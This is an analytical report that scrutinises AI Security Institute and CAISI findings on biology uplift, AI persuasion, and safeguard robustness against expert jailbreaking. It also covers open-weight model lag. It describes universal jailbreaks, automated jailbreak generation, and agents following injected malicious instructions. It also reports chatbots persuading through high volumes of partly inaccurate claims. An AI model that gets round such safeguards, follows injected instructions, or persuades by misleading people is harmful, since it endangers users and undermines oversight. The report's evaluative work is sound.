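AISI also ran an uplift study, which compares people who have AI help with people who don't. AISI asked non-experts to write a virology protocol, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Because the interval is well above 1, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

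The odds of success are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, 1 − p. The trend report doesn't give the success rates, so readers can't convert the odds ratio into probabilities without assuming a base rate.

Suppose 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol. Their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the AI group, which is a probability of 1.175 / 2.175, or 54%. The AI group would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times. The table shows the same calculation for other assumed base rates.

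| Assumed success with internet only | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | Range, at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | Ratio of probabilities, at 4.7 times the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 5% to 14% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when success is rare. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* nevertheless reported that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. The article also stated that AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but AISI describes laboratory checks of selected AI-generated protocols, not of protocols the non-experts wrote.

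The base rate matters for policy as well as accuracy. If AI raised the share of non-experts who could write a feasible protocol from 2% to 9%, most would still be unable to write one. An increase from 50% to 82% would mean that many could already do so without AI.

### Can novices do the laboratory work?

AISI gives the least detail about its boldest claim on uplift. It wrote that novices in its own unpublished research could complete difficult physical experiments with help from a language model, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The trend report gives no success rates, participant numbers or results for a comparison group, although AISI said it hoped to publish more.

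Without a comparison group, readers can't tell whether the novices would have succeeded anyway. The link between use and success doesn't show that the model helped, because a determined participant might both ask it more questions and work more carefully.

The best public test of the same question, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had a less dramatic result. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. They used harmless substitutes to work on five tasks that together modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers told them the goals but not how to reach them, and the staff who assessed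 the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

The trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome its researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

Such low completion rates make it hard to detect a benefit from AI. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless.

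The trial's result does count against a very large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, as it did for AISI's written protocol, about 19 people in the AI group (25%) would have finished instead of 4. The trial's 95% interval reaches only 2.6 times the internet group's completion rate, or about 17%. An effect at the low end of AISI's interval, 2.8 times the odds, would fall just inside the trial's interval. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, similarly concluded in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence there was no large effect.

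Some weaker evidence favoured the AI group. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint.

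### Why the results differ

Read literally, the two sets of findings barely conflict. AISI said that novices with AI can succeed, and four novices with AI did succeed in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Five novices without AI also succeeded, which shows why a comparison group matters. The claim about heavier use is more open to doubt. In the trial, participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real link.

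The study by Zhang and colleagues helps explain the larger contrast between written and physical work. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that needed only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. The novices used some of the same models as the participants in the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't be the reason one study found a large benefit and the other did not.

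The type of task is the more likely reason, although the participants also differed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only ten people had non-scientific backgrounds, and they answered most of the written questions. The 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did the coding tasks. In the laboratory, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show how to hold or examine something in a way that text may not. The models also made mistakes on a task that required precise choices of materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials about as often as the internet group.

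Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, so they could not benefit from the visual skills that AISI had measured. In the computer-based study, AI models working alone often did better than novices who used them. Testing a model alone can therefore overestimate what beginners will achieve with it, and a trial with inexperienced users can underestimate what they might achieve after more practice.

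Differences in when the models were released could still explain part of the gap between AISI's laboratory findings and the trial's results. Hong and colleagues used models available between June and August 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. AISI's report covers models up to October 2025 but doesn't give dates for its studies of novices. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly as people build better tools around the models.

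### Other trials and the cost of repeating them

Evidence from laboratories remains scarce. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology task with either an AI reasoning model or the internet alone. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still calls the laboratory evidence mixed and relies on the trial with 153 novices. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology might gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers.

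A larger study from July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested a model before its release. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", or testers who act as attackers. They compared access to the model with access to the internet and tried to balance the groups by previous experience with AI, which matters if the benefit depends heavily on how well people use a model.

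A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, writing for METR, proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the trial, which occupied a team of four for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, a small part of AISI's average budget of £60 million a year, so skilled staff and time are probably bigger obstacles than money.

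The results can change expert opinion. Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk converged after they saw the result and each other's predictions. They also thought a fivefold benefit in a future trial would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

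### Which social findings are trends

AISI's chapter on societal impacts covers many subjects, but only one of its main findings tracks the same measure over time. The table includes AISI's 2026 persuasion research, which came out after the trend report.

| Subject | What AISI measured | Period | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and accuracy | Models of different sizes and training | No regular series | Comparison between models |
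| AI against expert persuaders | AI and several groups of people | 2026 paper, with one follow-up | Snapshot |
| Election research | Voters' use of chatbots | Week before the 2024 election | Snapshot |
| Political knowledge | AI compared with internet search | Two trials | Snapshot |
| Emotional use | How often people used AI for support | One survey, covering a year | Snapshot |
| Finance tools | Autonomy offered by new tools | Monthly, December 2024 to July 2025 | Trend |

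### Persuasion

For the trend report, the AI Security Institute measured people's attitudes to political issues before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and compared the change with that in a control group. Models trained with more computing power were more persuasive. Further training aimed at persuasion had a larger effect, and allowed small open-source models to rival bigger, more expensive ones.

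AISI's main chart plots persuasion against computing power, not time, so it suggests that persuasion will improve if developers keep building larger models but doesn't show how fast. The most useful finding for policy may be that a model's size affects its persuasiveness less than its training does, because limiting access to the largest models would not stop someone from training a smaller one to persuade.

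AISI also found that some methods of making a model more persuasive made it less accurate. Telling models to fill a conversation with facts was the most effective strategy, but it lowered the share of their claims that were true. AISI also lists larger scale as a cause of lower accuracy, but the evidence for this is less clear than the main text implies. According to the chart's caption, open-source models became more accurate with size when AISI trained them for chat in the same way. The problem was mainly with developers' own models, whose accuracy varied widely.

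In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a chatbot could out-persuade a skilled person, a question the earlier work left open. The team, which included AISI and Oxford researchers, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again.

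AI moved opinion 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary members of the public. Its lead was 5.6 points over the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. After 43 of them practised against the AI and studied their earlier conversations, it still led by 4.1 points.

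The AI's advantage depended on how fast it wrote and how long its replies were. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. The results apply only to text, so they don't show that AI would win a spoken debate, where it couldn't deliver so much information at once.

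In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain.

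Most of the change in attitudes faded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had agreed to take part in online studies, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would first have to get people to talk to its chatbot for that long, perhaps more than once.

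### Elections, emotional support and finance

AISI's election research is more reassuring. In its survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI equates this with 13% of eligible voters, which implies that about two-fifths of eligible voters used chatbots at all. A single survey about one week can't show the "increasing use" of AI for political research that the executive summary describes.

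In two companion trials, conversational AI and ordinary internet search increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost the same amount. This is consistent with the persuasion experiments, because people in the trials were looking for information, whereas in the persuasion experiments the researchers had told the AI to change people's minds. A chatbot that is harmless when people use it to find information could still mislead them when it is told to persuade them. AISI also acknowledges that other studies have found a greater effect on misinformation.

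AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK, chosen to match the census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary rounds this up to "over a third" of UK citizens. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about two percentage points, so the true figure could be slightly above or below a third. The category is also broad, and the figure is weak evidence of how many people depend on a chatbot.

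AISI looked for signs of dependence in a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour, and many users described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. These accounts suggest that some people had become strongly attached to the service. But people who post during an outage are unlikely to be typical users, and any popular online service would probably draw a burst of complaints if it failed. AISI would need to compare this reaction with the reaction to an outage at another kind of service to show what was particular to AI companions.

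The finance research comes closest to showing a true trend. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. A language model sorted the tools into five levels of autonomy, and people reviewed the results. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published tools let agents carry out actions such as trades or asset transfers, instead of only reading and analysing data. The share rose most sharply in the final month.

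AISI concluded in its executive summary that people were increasingly trusting agents with such tasks. The data don't establish this, because they show what new tools offered, not how much money agents moved with them. AISI didn't verify the publishers' descriptions, and its count excludes private tools, including any that banks built for themselves.

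## Safeguards measured by the time experts need to defeat them

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, run monitoring software that can block a harmful answer before the user sees it, and ban users who appear malicious. AISI tests these safeguards by having its red-teamers try to make a model break its developer's rules, and it records how long they take.

The experts look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, so that an attacker doesn't have to start again with each question. AISI looks for attacks that reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, because an attack that garbled the model's answers would be of little use.

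By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would have given them all the same result, but measuring how long skilled staff must work to defeat the safeguards can distinguish a system that takes minutes from one that takes most of a day. AISI expects that novices would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though they could copy one that someone else had published.

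### Ten minutes against seven hours

AISI's central comparison covers two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Red-teamers attacked both with requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. On the earlier system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. The later system required a new attack that took over 7 hours, which AISI reports as about 40 times as long. AISI links the increase to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

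One pair of systems can't establish a trend for the industry. AISI chose these two from a larger number, and a different pair might have shown no improvement. It found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

Luck also affects how long a search takes. As a rough illustration, suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. The observed ratio between two search times would then fall within a factor of 39 of the true ratio 95% of the time, so an observed ratio of 42 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.1 (42 / 39) to 1,600 (42 × 39). Real searches are probably less random, because experts learn as they work. Even so, the comparison gives much stronger support for saying that the later system was harder to break than for saying that it was 40 times harder.

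The 10 minutes also partly reflect other people's work. Without the public weakness, the same expert might have needed hours to break the earlier system, and the ratio would have been much smaller. But if AISI's testers became better at finding jailbreaks over the six months, the 7 hours would understate how much the safeguards had improved.

### Uneven protection

AISI found large differences between companies. Experts needed very different amounts of time to defeat two recent frontier models' safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much companies spend on building and testing defences, and to which products they give the most advanced ones.

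Protection also varies within a single model. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak a model for other harmful purposes than for biological misuse. Some monitors cover only one subject, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. Cyber misuse is harder to block because defenders also need to find weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar difference in the company's own tests, where its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. The two sets of cases may not have been equally difficult, so the gap is only suggestive. Even within one category, AISI found that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

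Open-weight models are particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI broke these models' safeguards about as quickly as those of poorly defended closed models.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model by removing harmful material from its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method was effective and selective for models that work with proteins, but that further training might undo it. A user could therefore restore some of the missing ability, although this would take more work than switching off a monitor.

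### Capability and robustness

AISI found little evidence that more capable models resist attacks better, although they might be expected to, since they should be better at recognising what a user is trying to do. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their robustness, measured by the average success rate of attacks from its Agent Security Challenge, a public competition. It reported an R² of 0.097.

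R² shows how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another. The formula is

R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line / squared errors around the average)

R² ranges from 0, when the line predicts robustness no better than guessing the average for every model, to 1, when it predicts every model's robustness perfectly. An R² of 0.097 means differences in capability account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Knowing a model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%, because the square root of 1 − 0.097 is 0.95.

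A low R² doesn't prove that capability has no effect. In a sample of 20 models, chance could easily produce a link this weak or hide a stronger one. If most of the models had similar GPQA scores, the comparison would also be unlikely to detect a relationship. The success rate of ready-made attacks is also a different measure from the time an expert needs to invent a new one.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and money companies put into them. Differences within a single model are better evidence for this than the R², which can't show it because it doesn't include spending. AISI's experts needed much longer to break a model's biological safeguards than its other ones, even though the model was equally capable whichever harmful request it received. Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack if the main model can interpret an exchange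 that a weaker monitoring model can't.

### Safeguard tests in 2026

AISI does not appear to have repeated the comparison. In its list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026, no AISI title indicates an update to the expert-time figures. Most of its safeguard results from that year appear in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The three most detailed are in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and the GPT-5.6 card. All three concern cyber misuse, so none directly updates the 7-hour figure for biological misuse.

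| System | Type of request | Expert time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the 2025 report | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public weakness |
| Later system in the 2025 report | Biological | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including for tasks with several exchanges |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Cyber | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
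| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round, including for long tasks |

The results don't show that the time experts need has kept rising. If it had continued to grow 40-fold every six months from 7 hours, it would have reached about 280 hours after six months and more than 11,000 after a year. The times AISI published for cyber misuse in 2026 were mostly a matter of hours. They don't show a decline either, because the subjects and testing conditions had changed.

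Fable 5 held up best on long cyber tasks, which AISI's red-teamers could not reliably get it to complete in the time they had. These results were interim, and AISI was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI also warned that the time its red-teamers took was not a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

Anthropic later wrote that thousands of hours of testing by governments, private organisations and its own staff had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. This is compatible with AISI's findings because Anthropic uses the term for an attack that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. AISI's attack worked on individual questions within hours, but it was not reliable enough on longer tasks to qualify. Counting only universal jailbreaks would leave out this partial success.

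The results for GPT-5.6's safeguards are less favourable. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, and they appeared to leave the model's cyber abilities intact. AISI's staff could see internal information that real attackers lack, so the times they took probably understate how long an outsider would need. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before the release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

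The times are also harder to interpret when a developer changes its safeguards after AISI attacks them, because the published figure may apply to a version that no longer exists. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's six-hour attack, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

Later claims of progress come from the developers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The share that got through fell substantially, from 41% to 8.5%, but OpenAI's tests don't measure how long an expert would need to find an attack that works every time.

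Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, further attacks may depend more on computing power than on experts' time.

### What a jailbreak's severity adds

The number of hours measures how hard a jailbreak was to find but not how much harm it could do. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale that also considers how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, and how easily they could turn it into a working attack. On this scale, a jailbreak that took months to find could score zero if it only revealed a weakness that ordinary security software already detects.

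A dispute over Fable 5 showed why severity matters. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards, and on 12 June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic suspended it for all customers to comply, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic responded that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The company had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, blocking Fable 5 would do little to stop them, however quickly the researchers had found the jailbreak.

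### Are defences improving or still failing?

AISI's evidence supports the optimistic view that defences improve where companies invest in them. Biological safeguards received more attention and became harder to break at some companies, while less protected subjects and products lagged behind. On this view, governments should press companies to extend their best protections to more products and kinds of misuse. Testing by government institutes can help. Anthropic says that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found weaknesses in several versions of its defences, and that it used these findings to strengthen them.

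The same results also fit a pessimistic reading. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, and its experts found more in 2026. A government that accepts this reading would not approve the wide release of a dangerous capability just because the model had strong safeguards. It would want developers to limit the most sensitive abilities to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5. It would also prepare hospitals, companies and public services for attacks by people who get past the safeguards.

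The two readings are compatible because one concerns how long a defence lasts and the other whether it eventually fails. How much each one matters depends on the attacker. Seven hours is about one working day, which a state or an organised criminal group with the right specialist can easily spare. The same safeguards could stop a novice who can't find a new attack and has no published one to copy. A longer search also gives the company more chances to notice suspicious activity and close the account.

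AISI presents safeguards as a way to gain time. It describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily obtain it. Governments and companies can use this period to repair vulnerable systems and strengthen other defences. The delay is temporary even if nobody breaks the safeguards, because equally capable models become cheaper to build over time, and another developer may release one with weaker protection or none.

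## Measuring how far some models trail others

To estimate how long safeguards can delay misuse, researchers measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls.

### How to calculate the lag

For the trend report, the AI Security Institute started with closed models that were at the frontier when they came out. For each one, it found the first open-weight model to match or beat its score on the same tests and counted the months between the two release dates.

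Open models have not yet matched some closed models, which makes the average lag hard to calculate. In this invented example, an analyst measures the lag in January 2026.

| Closed model | Released | First open-weight match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months |
| B | July 2024 | March 2025 | 8 months |
| C | January 2025 | None yet | At least 12 months |
| D | July 2025 | None yet | At least 6 months |

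The average for A and B is 7 months, but the average for all four would be 8 months even if open-weight models matched C and D immediately. If they matched C in April 2026 and D in June, the lags would be 15 and 11 months and the average would be 10. Leaving out C and D makes the average too short because a closed model is included only after open-weight models match it, so the slow cases are added later. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they use statistical methods that would count C as "at least 12 months" instead of discarding it.

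AISI's charts show unmatched models with dotted lines, but the trend report doesn't explain whether its headline figures allow for them.

Researchers can instead start with an open-weight model and find when the best closed model was last at that level. This avoids the problem of missing matches, but it measures how old the abilities of today's open-weight models are, rather than how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index of general ability in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open-weight models will need to gain the other nine points.

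### The 2025 estimate

The trend report put the lag at four to eight months, a range made up of two separate estimates rather than a margin of error. The four-month estimate came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, using eight sets of tests in maths, coding, languages and reasoning. The eight-month estimate came from METR's time horizons. AISI called the METR figure an upper bound without giving a reason. The reason may be that METR had not tested every open-weight model, so an untested one might have caught up sooner.

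AISI offered two explanations for the disagreement. Developers that trail the frontier may focus more on doing well in popular tests like those in the Artificial Analysis index. Open-weight models may also have more trouble with the long tasks that METR uses.

*How far behind are open models* (2026), from the group that runs the machine-learning coding test WeirdML, gives some support to the first explanation. It measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The lag was 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones, which developers can more easily train for. This doesn't rule out AISI's second explanation, because METR's tasks are both private and long. The private results may also exaggerate the lag, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose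 technical faults can lower the scores.

AISI relied on outside data for this estimate, although it had run its own cyber tests on open-weight models in 2025. It did not publish the lag it found in those tests, 6 to 10 months, until July 2026. That figure would have been more relevant to a reader worried about cyber-attacks than the one in the trend report.

In the trend report, the direction of change is also less certain than the executive summary suggests. The summary says the gap narrowed over two years. According to the main text, it narrowed for a year and a half until January 2025, and the trend since then depends on the test. The WeirdML group found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

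### AISI's own cyber study

AISI published its first estimate based on its own tests in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI left out 26 tasks from its full suite so that it could compare the results with those of older models.

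GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty, which put it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which put it five months behind. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI concluded from these results that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months.

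The range is too favourable to DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then, so it trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that test. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks, and because a model that stops partway may lack either cyber skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

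The token limit probably didn't distort the comparison on narrow tasks. When AISI repeated it with the full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models could have grown even as the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, because each month of lag represents a larger gap when closed models improve faster. Suppose the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of the two ranges. When the time horizon of the best closed models was doubling every 8 months, a lag of 8 months meant that their horizon was twice as long as that of open-weight models. At AISI's later estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a lag of 5.5 months makes it 2^(5.5/4.7), or about 2.3, times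 as long.

The new range also does not cover the largest recent advances, because neither of the open-weight models matched Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its result is not a prediction of how long future open-weight models will take to match those two models.

A lag in months also leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. An attacker with little money might therefore achieve more with a much cheaper model that trails the frontier.

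### Epoch AI's estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better.

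This rule is generous to open-weight models. Epoch bootstrapped the scores, as AISI does with time horizons, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is easier to pass when the scores are less certain. If Epoch had required a higher estimated score, the average lag would have been six months. Epoch also warns that it may underestimate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models.

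Epoch's earlier estimate was three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its figures don't show the narrowing that AISI found in cyber skills. The list *Open-weight models* on Epoch's website includes a separate cyber estimate from 16 October 2026. On Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This overlaps the upper end of AISI's July range, but the two estimates cover different models and tests.

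### What CAISI compared

The US center compares models by country rather than by type of release. The two comparisons overlap because most leading open-weight models have been Chinese. When the WeirdML group repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, its results for the period after July 2024 barely changed.

The table lists five evaluations that CAISI published between September 2025 and July 2026, the last of them jointly with AISI. The two from July came out after the reported order to stop publishing.

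| Chinese models and publication date | Main US models | Tests of ability | Access to the Chinese model | Main scores, Chinese against US | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13 of the 19 benchmarks | Not given in the announcement | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | None stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 benchmarks | Not given in the announcement | Cybench: 40% against 74%; SWE-Bench Verified: 56% against 67% | None stated |
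| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | CAISI's own cloud servers | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 32% against 71%; SWE-Bench Verified: 74% against 81% | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, 17 July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 benchmarks | CAISI's own cloud servers | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 39% against 71%; SWE-Bench Verified: 75% against 90% | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber, from release dates |
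| Kimi K3, 23 July 2026 | Leading US models | ExploitBench and a simulated network | Tests before the public release of the weights | ExploitBench: 32% against an average of 76% | None stated |

The first evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covered security as well as ability. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents using that model were 12 times as likely as those using the US models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks.

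CAISI described Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models scored the same on the cyber benchmark Cybench. Kimi did better in mathematics, where it beat every US model in the comparison on one of the two tests.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated the lag with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

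P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. It converts ability to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

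The method gives each model a single ability score, which can hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the US models in mathematics but was far behind GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and on CAISI's PortBench test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. The lag relevant to someone who needs a mathematics assistant would therefore be much shorter than the lag relevant to someone worried about hacking.

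CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The report did not give a lag in months, but the release dates imply lags of about six and four months. The cyber result agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, which makes it more convincing because the two institutes mostly used different tests.

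### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot released the model's weights only afterwards, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests.

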